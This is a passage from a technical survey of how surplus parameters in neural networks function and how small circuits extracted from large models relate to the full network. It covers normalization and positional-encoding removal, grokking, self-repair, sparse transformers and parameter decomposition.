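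Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small with the measured effects of subtracting each head's output. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model and 58% in a fine-tuned model that kept its normalization. In the model without normalization, the error was exactly zero, which follows from the algebra.

Researchers expected removing layer normalization to improve a second method, attribution patching, because they had blamed normalization for its errors. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how a model's output would change if a component had the value it takes on a different input, which is much faster than testing each replacement. Removing normalization made the estimates no more accurate, so other nonlinear parts of the transformer are probably responsible for the errors.

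### Dropping positional encodings

An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for every token up to that point. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Nothing in this calculation depends on a token's position. Most language models therefore use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

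A transformer can represent word order without positional encoding because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly and the text begins with a special start token. The start token gets a weight of 1/5 at position 5 and 1/50 at position 50, so later layers can compute the position from that weight.

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, explain why a transformer without positional embeddings learns slowly. At initialization, the vectors representing different tokens are small and nearly equal, so every key gets nearly the same score and attention is almost uniform. Each head then outputs something close to an average of all the tokens so far. These averages are even more alike than the tokens, so attention in the next layer is also almost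 uniform. Gelberg and colleagues prove that if the tokens' initial vectors differ by at most a small amount ε, the gradients that would make a head attend more to certain positions are at most a constant times ε in every layer, and exactly zero if all the tokens are identical. With rotary encoding, heads can attend more to some positions from the start, and these gradients are much larger.

To test whether the encoding is needed only for learning, Gelberg and colleagues trained models with about 500 million parameters for 16,000 steps, or about 16 billion tokens. They removed the encoding at different points and continued training without it.

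| Steps with rotary encoding | Steps without | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 23.77 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 22.42 |
| 14,000 | 2,000 | 21.73 |
| 16,000 | 0 | 21.72 |

The first and third models have the same final architecture and the same total training, but the one that had the encoding for 14,000 steps is clearly better. It also matches the model that kept the encoding throughout. Unlike that model, it used a learning rate more than three times the original peak for its last 2,000 steps, which it trained without the encoding.

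Other work confirms that models trained without any positional encoding do worse. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) reports a perplexity of 21.0 for a billion-parameter model without one, compared with 17.2–17.5 for models with various encodings, although the disadvantage shrinks as models grow. But training doesn't seem to need much of the encoding. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential* (2026) applied the rotation to only some of the numbers in each query and key. In one set of models, perplexity on a test of predicting a passage's last word was 23.0 when all the numbers were rotated, 23.3 when 10% were and 27.7 when 4% were.

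Removing the encoding can also help the finished model. Rotary encoding works poorly on texts longer than those in training because they produce larger rotations that did not occur in training. Gelberg and colleagues removed it from SmolLM, a published model with 360 million parameters. The model then found a number hidden in a text twice as long as its training texts 75% of the time, compared with 48% for the best of the methods that adjust the rotations instead. They also removed the encoding from models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, training each on 20 billion more tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model, Llama 2, averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks, compared with 20.0 for the original and 21.9 for the best adjustment method.

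### Later tests of the method

*Reversible Foundations* used the procedure on a model with 9 billion parameters. Removing the positional encoding raised the loss by about 0.12, but the model recovered quickly. The developers removed it before the final phase of training, when the learning rate is very low, because they thought the weights would be harder to change afterwards. They didn't test the model on longer texts. Most of the model's layers process tokens in order and update a running memory, which gives it another source of information about word order, so its quick recovery is weaker evidence that ordinary transformers would recover as well.

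*Why a control model exists*, the documentation for a modified version of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, reports a less favorable result. The developer removed the rotary encoding and trained the model on a billion more tokens, then trained a second copy on the same tokens with the encoding in place.

| Version | Extra training | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 3.082 | 21.80 |
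| Encoding kept | 1 billion tokens | 2.657 | 14.25 |
| Encoding removed | 1 billion tokens | 2.826 | 16.88 |

Removing the encoding made the model worse by 0.169 compared with the second copy, which kept the encoding and had the same extra training. The model without the encoding still did better than the original, but because of the extra training. It also failed on texts longer than the 2,048 tokens used in that training, where the method should help most.

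This was a single run by one developer, and a billion tokens may be too few. Gelberg and colleagues used at least 20 billion for their published models. But their comparisons with the original SmolLM and Llama 2 also have a weakness, because only the modified models received extra training. For example, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM averaged 60.3% on six standard benchmarks before the change and 60.6% after it, but the extra training could have hidden a small drop in performance. The 16,000-step experiment avoids this problem because all its models trained for the same time.

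### Unneeded, or replaced by other weights?

These components contain few or no trainable parameters. Rotary encoding has none, and the layer normalizations in GPT-2 Small have about 38,000, or 0.03% of the model. The engineer mainly removes an operation, and the remaining weights may have to compensate for its absence.

Consecutive linear layers can be merged, and batch normalization can be folded into adjacent weights, without changing the network's output. A projection head can be removed without a replacement because the final output doesn't depend on it. However, the original GPT-2 models stopped working when all their layer normalization was removed at once, and they could work without it only after fine-tuning changed their other weights.

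Baroni and colleagues found signs that the weights had learned to produce lists of numbers that need little normalization. In GPT-2 Medium, the list for the first token in a text normally grows to a length of about 3,600, several times that of other tokens. After they removed layer normalization, it stayed between about 300 and 500. If every list has a similar σ, dividing by σ is almost the same as dividing by a constant. The penalty encouraged this change, but it also happened in runs without the penalty.

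There is less evidence about positional encodings. An informal experiment on LessWrong, *massive activations in drope evidence for attention*, compared Llama 2 with a version from which Gelberg and colleagues had removed the positional encodings. Disrupting a few very large values in the original model's queries and keys broke it. The modified model had fewer of these values in its queries, and the same disruption made it only somewhat worse. This suggests that its attention had reorganized, but it doesn't show how the model now keeps track of word order.

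Some functions of layer normalization were lost when it was removed. In GPT-2 Medium, three neurons in the last feedforward layer help regulate the model's confidence through the final normalization. Baroni and colleagues found the same three neurons in the model without normalization, but replacing their values with averages no longer had any effect. That model was also overconfident. It concentrated more probability on fewer tokens than the original did, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Anyone who studied only the modified model would wrongly conclude that the three neurons do nothing in the original.

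## What do the surplus parameters do in the finished network?

Many surplus parameters are still active in the finished network. Some duplicate what other neurons have learned, which makes the output slightly more accurate. Others counteract or back up particular components, or are left over from a strategy the network used earlier in training. In small networks trained with weight decay, however, the weights of most neurons can shrink to almost zero once a few neurons have learned the rule.

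### Duplicates that average out noise

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, tested how much neurons duplicate one another by deleting them at random. They trained image classifiers with 512 or 1,024 neurons in the last hidden layer. Then they kept a random group of these neurons, set the others to zero and measured the test error without retraining. They did this for 500 random groups of each size. Above a critical group size, the error followed the curve

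error ≈ lowest error + constant ÷ √(neurons kept)

Quadrupling the number of neurons kept halves the gap between the error and its lowest value, which is the error of 20 full-width networks combined. This pattern holds down to a critical size, which was about 50 neurons for telling odd digits from even ones, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. In smaller groups the error rose more steeply because they lacked some of the features the task requires.

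Averaging independent measurements reduces noise at the same square-root rate, which suggests that each large enough group is a noisy copy of the whole layer. Two other results support this. A linear formula reconstructed the whole layer's outputs from one such group almost perfectly, and the small errors were nearly uncorrelated. A group of the critical size still classified almost all the training images correctly. By this measure, the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network contained about five copies of a sufficient set of neurons.

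These copies appeared only when the networks trained with weight decay and fitted their training data perfectly. The widest ResNet-50 that Doimo and colleagues trained on ImageNet had 8,192 neurons in its last layer, but it still misclassified about 8% of its training images and had no such copies. A network that hasn't fitted its data perfectly can apparently use extra neurons for new features. If this also holds for language models, which don't fit their training text perfectly, they may contain few such copies.

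### Memorized answers and their removal

Some weights store answers that the network later stops using. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on most other pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking.

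The finished network treats the numbers as positions on a circle. It gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score close to

sum over five values of k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

All five cosine waves equal 1 for the right answer, but for wrong answers they are out of step and partly cancel. Knowing this let Nanda and colleagues track the general solution and the memorized answers separately, by keeping or removing the five waves at different points in training.

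The network memorized its training examples in the first 1,400 epochs. Over the next 8,000, the general solution grew and gradually took over on those examples, but test accuracy stayed low because the memorized answers still interfered on new pairs. Test accuracy jumped only during a cleanup phase, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000, when weight decay removed most of the remaining memorization. Even in the finished network, removing everything except the five waves lowered the already tiny loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful.

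Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = error on the training examples + α × ½ × sum of squared weights

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that this penalty favors whichever solution produces the same logits with smaller weights. Suppose the squared weights of a memorizing circuit must sum to 400 to produce a given logit, while those of a general circuit must sum to 100. The penalties, α/2 times each sum, are 200α and 50α, so gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one. The memorizing circuit appears first only because it is faster to learn.

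A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every additional example, while a general one does not. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorization is more efficient below a critical amount of data. They confirmed this by taking a network that had already learned the general solution and training it further on a much smaller set of examples, which made its test accuracy collapse.

At least for this task, the memorizing weights look more like a by-product of training than something the network needs in order to learn the general solution. When Nanda and colleagues used enough training data, the training and test losses fell together. In a simple simulation by Varma and colleagues, the delay before generalization disappeared when the memorizing and general solutions were equally fast to learn.

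Cleanup can leave a network using only a few of its neurons. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on the parity of 3 bits out of 40, using 1,000 examples. They then looked for the smallest group of neurons that could reproduce all the network's predictions, removing those with the smallest weights first. After grokking, this group contained six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. The weights of these neurons were about as large as those of the others until shortly before the jump in accuracy. They then grew rapidly, while the weights of most other neurons shrank toward zero.

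Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork, which fits the training examples, and a sparse one, which learns the rule. More than 99% of the neurons are surplus in the finished network. They may still have been useful during training, since Edelman and colleagues found that extra width helps with sparse parity when examples are limited. The surviving sparse subnetwork isn't the smallest possible, because four neurons can compute the same parity.

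The early solution can also be more than a list of memorized answers. In a separate experiment on addition, Merrill and colleagues' transformer answered some new sums correctly before grokking. Its accuracy matched what it would get by swapping the two numbers in the sums it had seen.

Most of this evidence comes from small artificial tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, grokking also occurs on other tasks, and researchers can cause or prevent it by changing the size of the initial weights. But they usually have to work out the finished mechanism before they can trace how it develops, which is much harder in a large language model.

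### Strategies that appear and fade

A network can also replace one working strategy with another. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning, the ability to use examples in the input without changing any weights, can emerge during training and later disappear. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues investigated why, using a two-layer attention-only transformer.

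Each input showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character to label. One of the first two was always the same character as the third, drawn differently, and each character kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore either copy the label from the matching example or use the label it had learned from earlier inputs.

At first, the network mostly copied the label of the matching example. Between about 3 million and 20 million training inputs, it gradually shifted to recalling which label belonged to the character, looking for that label in the input and copying it, even if that label stood next to the wrong character.

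The two strategies share the second layer. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, the network's behavior hardly changed, except at the very beginning of training. The switch took place in the first layer, where the heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. Sharing a layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. New networks learned very slowly on data that required in-context learning, but they learned quickly when given the second layer of a finished network.

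Singh and colleagues summarized this mixture of cooperation and competition in a toy model:

loss = (A + μ) × B + α × competition

A and B measure how far in-context learning and the final strategy are from complete. Some parameters contribute to both, and the last term penalizes having both at once. The first term falls to zero when the final strategy is complete, but μ × B remains when only in-context learning is complete. The final strategy therefore replaces in-context learning, even if in-context learning is faster to learn. If μ is zero, in-context learning stays. Singh and colleagues created a similar situation in the transformer by making the matching example identical to the third image, and in-context learning persisted.

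The final strategy may still bear traces of the earlier one. The finished network scored 98.7% on inputs that test the final strategy, but only 57.5% when the first layer could no longer affect the second layer's keys, which help determine where its heads attend. Guessing would score about 50%. A network with only one layer can learn the same strategy, so this dependence may have developed because in-context learning needed two layers. But the first layer may also still be useful, as Singh and colleagues believe that its heads convert the labels into a standard form for the second layer. Comparing this network with one that never learned in context would help to separate the two explanations.

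### Explaining a component by its history

In an essay for The Gradient, Naomi Saphra argues that a component's history may explain its presence better than any current use. She criticizes researchers who examine only the finished model and then invent a purpose for whatever they find. A component may have lost its purpose, which she compares to the tailbone. It may also have been needed for a later structure to develop, as light sensing was for complex eyes. Or it may be a side effect of training that never had a use.

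She proposes repeating every analysis on several checkpoints from training. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time. She told Quanta Magazine about a language model that became much better at certain difficult points of grammar immediately after an internal structure formed. Researchers can also train many copies from different random weights and check whether those with the structure behave differently from those without it.

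Such correlations don't establish causes, as Saphra acknowledges, so researchers also have to intervene during training. They can prevent a component from forming in one network and remove it from the finished version of another. Together, the results would suggest different roles:

| Preventing it from forming | Removing it after training | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | Needed for learning only |
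| Harmful | Harmful | Needed in the final computation, and perhaps for learning |
| Harmless or helpful | Harmless | Side effect of training |
| Harmless or helpful | Harmful | Dispensable at first, but other parts came to depend on it |

The first layer in Singh and colleagues' network seems to belong in the last row, because a one-layer network can learn the final strategy. The table is reliable only if each intervention affects just the component it targets. But a network may form a substitute for a missing component, which would make the original look unnecessary for learning even if it had helped.

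### Backups and counterweights

Removing a component from a finished network can also mislead because other components may compensate, an effect called self-repair. In one test, GPT-2 small is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and the correct output is Mary. Three attention heads copy her name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

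*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. When the researchers disrupted an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the leading token's logit. Some of this came from another attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from feedforward layers that normally reduce this logit and now reduced it less.

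The model never loses a layer in normal use, so its ability to compensate for a missing one looks like a waste of parameters. The model was trained without dropout, which teaches a network to work with missing neurons, so dropout can't explain this ability. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break components during training, which would make backups useful while the network learns. If so, the backups would be a clear case of parameters that serve learning but not the final computation.

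Compensation is less reliable on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and some predictions improved. They estimate that perhaps 30% of the compensation comes from the final layer normalization. Removing a head usually lowers σ, the number this step divides by, which amplifies what the other components contribute.

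Some apparent backups may be at work all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of that signal from 1, its normal value, through 0 to −1, its value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component to the right answer was close to a straight line:

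contribution = constant + γ × λ

Of the 81 later components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A backup that switches on only after a failure would have stayed flat until the signal became weak and then risen. They call the components with negative slopes counterweights. Counterweights normally oppose the signal, and their opposition weakens when the signal does. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

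*Copy Suppression* (2023) distinguishes two mechanisms in the name task. When the three main heads are removed, backup heads attend more to the right name and copy it, while other heads that normally suppress the name attend less to it. Both changes are compatible with a gradual response. But Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task and chose components whose weights already linked them to words about truth, so they can't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

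Their approach also shows why an ablation may do more than remove a signal. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, so the neutral value is 2. For a true statement, setting the neuron to 1 gives λ = −1, but setting it to 0 gives λ = −2, a stronger signal for "false" than its normal one. Zero ablation can therefore overstate how much a model depends on a component, although compensation can hide that dependence.

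Vision models can compensate too. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) replaced whole blocks of an image model with disturbances of equal size and found that the compensation depended on what the block had computed as well as on the disturbance's size.

### Room for later learning

Parameters that a network doesn't need for its current task may still help it learn the next one. Networks that keep training on new tasks can gradually lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks on a long series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. At one learning rate, up to 25% of the neurons were dead after 800 tasks, stuck at zero like the one in the two-neuron network.

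Methods that kept neurons from dying greatly reduced the loss of plasticity, which suggests that dead neurons are one of its causes. Random initial weights are also small and give the neurons varied functions, and training may remove these advantages too. A network's capacity for further learning therefore depends on the state of its spare neurons as well as their number.

Pruning could remove some of this capacity, depending on what it deletes. Deleting dead neurons removes little of it, because they can't learn unless an engineer gives them new random weights. Deleting active neurons that contribute little removes more, because they still receive gradients and could take on a new function. A fixed mask also prevents deleted connections from growing back. RigL avoids this by replacing connections during training.

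Pruned networks retain some ability to learn, since retraining repairs much of the damage from pruning. But that shows only that they can relearn a task they once knew. To measure how much the surplus parameters help with later learning, researchers could train a full network and a pruned copy on the same long series of new tasks and compare how quickly each learns. Adding a third network, with fresh random weights in place of the deleted ones, would show whether the old surplus weights help more than new ones.

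## Does a small extracted circuit explain the large network?

A small circuit can reproduce one behavior of a large network and still leave out much of what the network uses to produce it. Researchers hope that if most weights served only learning, deleting them will leave a circuit small enough to understand. They have managed this for a few simple behaviors, mainly in models they trained for the purpose. Whether the circuit explains the original network depends on how they found it and what they tested.

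### Learning which parts to keep

Some searches remove parts step by step. ACDC, introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), starts at the output and works back toward the inputs, deleting as many connections as it can without lowering performance on the chosen task. Other searches learn a mask. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) recounts how this approach grew out of work on lottery tickets, but here the weights stay at their trained values and only the mask changes.

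Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a search of this kind. Their circuits consist of nodes, such as single neurons or single numbers that an attention head passes on, and the search gives each node a trainable number τ. If τ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the search freezes the node at its average value, which is mean ablation. It then minimizes

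task loss + c × number of nodes kept

Gao and colleagues start with c = 0.0001, so a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001. Ordinary gradient descent can't adjust τ, because a node switches on or off abruptly and the slope is zero everywhere else. The search uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. It found much smaller circuits than they got by ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the loss.

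### Networks trained to be sparse

In ordinary language models, circuits made of such small parts are usually too large to understand. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the share of weights they kept over the first half of training, which is called annealing. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

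These models still need surplus parameters to learn. Throughout training, the optimizer computes gradients and running averages for all the weights, including those currently at zero, so a deleted weight can return. Annealing helped substantially, but schedules that removed weights within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. Continuing to compute gradients for every weight may therefore matter more than a long dense phase. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a model without adding nonzero weights, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller, perhaps because training had more positions in which to place those weights.

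The models had to complete 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. At the same overall training loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
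2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The query at the current token is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position to the current one. A positive signal makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative signal a single one.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Only some nodes have the same meaning in all the code the model trained on. Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and interpreting each one took roughly a day of a researcher's work.

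Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because chips process scattered zeros inefficiently. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

To study existing dense models, they train a sparse model alongside a dense one and connect the two with bridges. Before each attention and feedforward layer, one part of the bridge converts the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion and also requires that each model can continue a computation the other has started.

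In one test, the dense model received a string that opened with a double quotation mark. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the dense model responds to the translated signal, but they don't show that it computes the signal with the same circuit.

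Pruning a trained network may not make it easier to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) finds that pruning a vision transformer makes its weights more modular, but not its computation.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a weight in the feedforward layers has one short description that holds on all text. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted".

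To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. To pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight completely, and keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply could undo no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of all positions, because a rule that applied everywhere would not explain anything.

The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a rule that passed.

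| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between them is the best evidence that sparsity helps. But even in the sparse models, most of the remaining weights had no reliable description of this kind. They may have several uses, or a use that a short rule can't describe. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

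### A search can build what it finds

A mask search can produce a computation that the original network never performed. Strong lottery tickets are the extreme case, because the original network is untrained. Zhou and colleagues found masks that gave such networks 86% accuracy on handwritten digits.

A mask over a trained network could mislead in the same way if it has enough freedom. *Break It Down* (2023) uses masks to look for subnetworks that handle parts of a task. One of these masks keeps 8.1 million of 19.4 million weights, and by the earlier formula, such a mask can hold about 19 million bits. The study therefore repeats its search on networks with random weights, since equally good results there would mean that the subnetworks did not depend on anything the model had learned.

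Random masks are a weaker control. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) compares its learned masks with 20 random ones of the same size and also tests the learned masks on new prompts. If the random masks fail, the choice of neurons matters. But random masks would usually fail on an untrained network too, even if a learned mask could make that network work.

The search for Gao and colleagues' quotation circuit had much less freedom. Choosing 12 nodes out of, say, 200,000 takes fewer than 200 bits, which leaves little room to build an elaborate new mechanism, although this task does not need one.

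They also tested whether their circuits were necessary. If the search had assembled a circuit from parts that the model used for other purposes, removing those parts should have done little harm to performance on the task. When they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed. By this measure, the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. In other models, the test may understate a circuit's importance because backup parts can take over when the circuit is removed. The test also doesn't show that the circuit includes everything that matters.

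### Looking at parts in isolation

Even without a mask search, a researcher can misread a network by examining one attention head or weight matrix at a time. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studies this problem in small transformers that learn to produce correctly nested brackets of several types. The textbook method keeps a list of open brackets, called a stack, and removes the most recent one first. A researcher might therefore expect attention to focus on the last bracket still open.

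The paper proves that two-layer transformers of a certain kind can solve the task perfectly if and only if their attention satisfies a balance condition. A completed pair such as [ ] does not affect which bracket may close next, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, and most look nothing like a stack. In experiments, trained networks typically did not have the stack-like pattern.

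The paper also uses the idea behind strong lottery tickets to prove that a single component, inspected in isolation, can look the same in large transformers that compute different functions. In a toy network whose first layer multiplies its input by 2 and whose second layer multiplies by 3, the output is 6 times the input. Changing the second layer's multiplier to −3 makes the output −6 times the input but leaves the first layer the same.

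This argument applies to interpreting parts in isolation, not to tracing how they work together. The quotation circuit is less vulnerable to it because Gao and colleagues followed the signal from the input to the output and changed it along the way. The theorem also shows which solutions could exist, not which ones training usually produces. Training can favor more regular solutions. When the researchers added a penalty for unbalanced attention, the transformers handled longer sequences better.

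### Many circuits for one behavior

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a behavior has only one valid explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could try every possible circuit, and 85 of these computed XOR perfectly on their own.

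They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 across all circuits.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two formulas for XOR:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

To test each formula, the researchers matched its intermediate values, such as "A or B", to groups of neurons. They then changed an intermediate value in the formula, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether both gave the same answer. Both formulas passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network, so even this intervention could not determine which formula the network used.

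Surplus neurons made the problem worse, as the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, possibly because the tasks had to share the same neurons. A language model also has to fit many tasks into its weights, so it may allow fewer explanations for its size, but nobody can list them all to check. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

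These counts may overstate the disagreement. Some of the 85 circuits could differ only by a harmless connection, which would hardly make them rival theories. Several explanations can also be equally useful for predicting or controlling the network. But the two formulas describe different intermediate steps, so someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR needs a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would settle which explanation is right, since a circuit isn't wrong just because it has one more node. They suggest that a good explanation should also account for the parts it leaves out.

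### Familiar inputs and new ones

A simplified model can match the original on the inputs used to build it but diverge on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, a paper by Friedman and colleagues that Gao and colleagues cite, discusses this problem. Pythia-70m is a small example of the same risk, since 12% of its weights had a rule that worked on the original text, but only 0.4% had one that worked reliably on new text.

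One reply is to use the circuit to predict something surprising about the full model. Gao and colleagues did this with a task in which the model must close one or two square brackets at the end of a list. The circuit marks each opening bracket, and an attention head averages these marks over the whole text. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

The average falls as the text gets longer, from 0.1 for two opening brackets among 20 tokens to 0.025 for two among 80. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a simple one. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model treat a simple list as nested by placing an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before it.

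Predicting the full model's errors is stronger evidence than a good score on the original task, because a circuit that fit by chance would be unlikely to predict them. This result supports the averaging step in particular, but other parts of the description could still be wrong.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean ablation. It requires the behavior to stay the same when every part left out of a circuit takes on values from unrelated inputs, not just its average. It also requires that two values of a node be interchangeable if the explanation gives them the same meaning. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the first requirement alone much harder to meet than mean ablation.

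### Accounting for all the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the whole network instead of one task. It splits the weights into simple components that must add up to the original weights, then looks for the components that each input needs. Two methods from 2025, Attribution-based and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, worked mainly on toy models. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight table W so that

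W = component 1 + component 2 + … + remainder

Each component only measures how strongly the layer's input points in one direction and writes that amount in another direction. The remainder contains whatever the components miss, and it is trained to be small and unimportant.

For every token, a separate network gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the component by a number between g and 1. A component with importance 1 has to stay fully on, while one with importance 0 can be on, off or partly on. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination. Since there are too many combinations to try them all, the method tests random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones. Braun and colleagues call the second test adversarial.

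This method is much stricter than switching off all the unimportant components together. Suppose one component adds 5 to a value and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary mask search could classify both as idle. But removing only one changes the value by 5, so this method must count both as important. The entangled leftover attention heads that Naomi Saphra describes would be an example.

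The decomposition of the language model had about 10,000 active components, and an average token needed 205 of them, or 2%. Other tokens use the remaining 98%, so the model as a whole still needs them. Each component takes between about 1,500 and 3,800 numbers to write down, so all 10,000 or so take 15 to 38 million, compared with about 28 million weights in the tables they replace. The decomposition reduces how much a researcher has to examine for one input, but it doesn't make the model smaller.

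The parts that seem idle also matter more than their small effect on the loss suggests. The table shows the loss with different parts switched off. The last column shows what fraction of its original training the full model needed to reach the same loss.

| What stays on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, but not the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
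| Important components, with the others partly on at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Leaving out the remainder raises the loss by only 0.01, but the last 18% of training lowered it by just as much. With only the components marked as important left on, the model performs about as well as it did after an eighth of its training or less. So either the method misses some important components, or many seemingly idle ones make small contributions that add up.

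Braun and colleagues also used the components to show how a small circuit can mislead. Given the words "The princess lost", their model predicts "her" with a probability of 59%. They looked for the components responsible, first with an ordinary mask search and then with one that included adversarial tests.

| Circuit | Components | Probability of "her" | Probability under adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
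| Ordinary mask search | 6 | 90% | Below 0.05% |
| Search with adversarial tests | 150 | 100% | 44% |

The six-component circuit is easy to read. One path carries the gender of "princess" to the next word, and another encodes that "lost" often comes before a word such as "her". The circuit also works for "The lady lost". But it predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does, because it leaves out paths that favor other words. When the adversarial test restores some of those paths, the prediction collapses. The six components contribute to the answer, but they don't explain how the full model ranks it above the alternatives.

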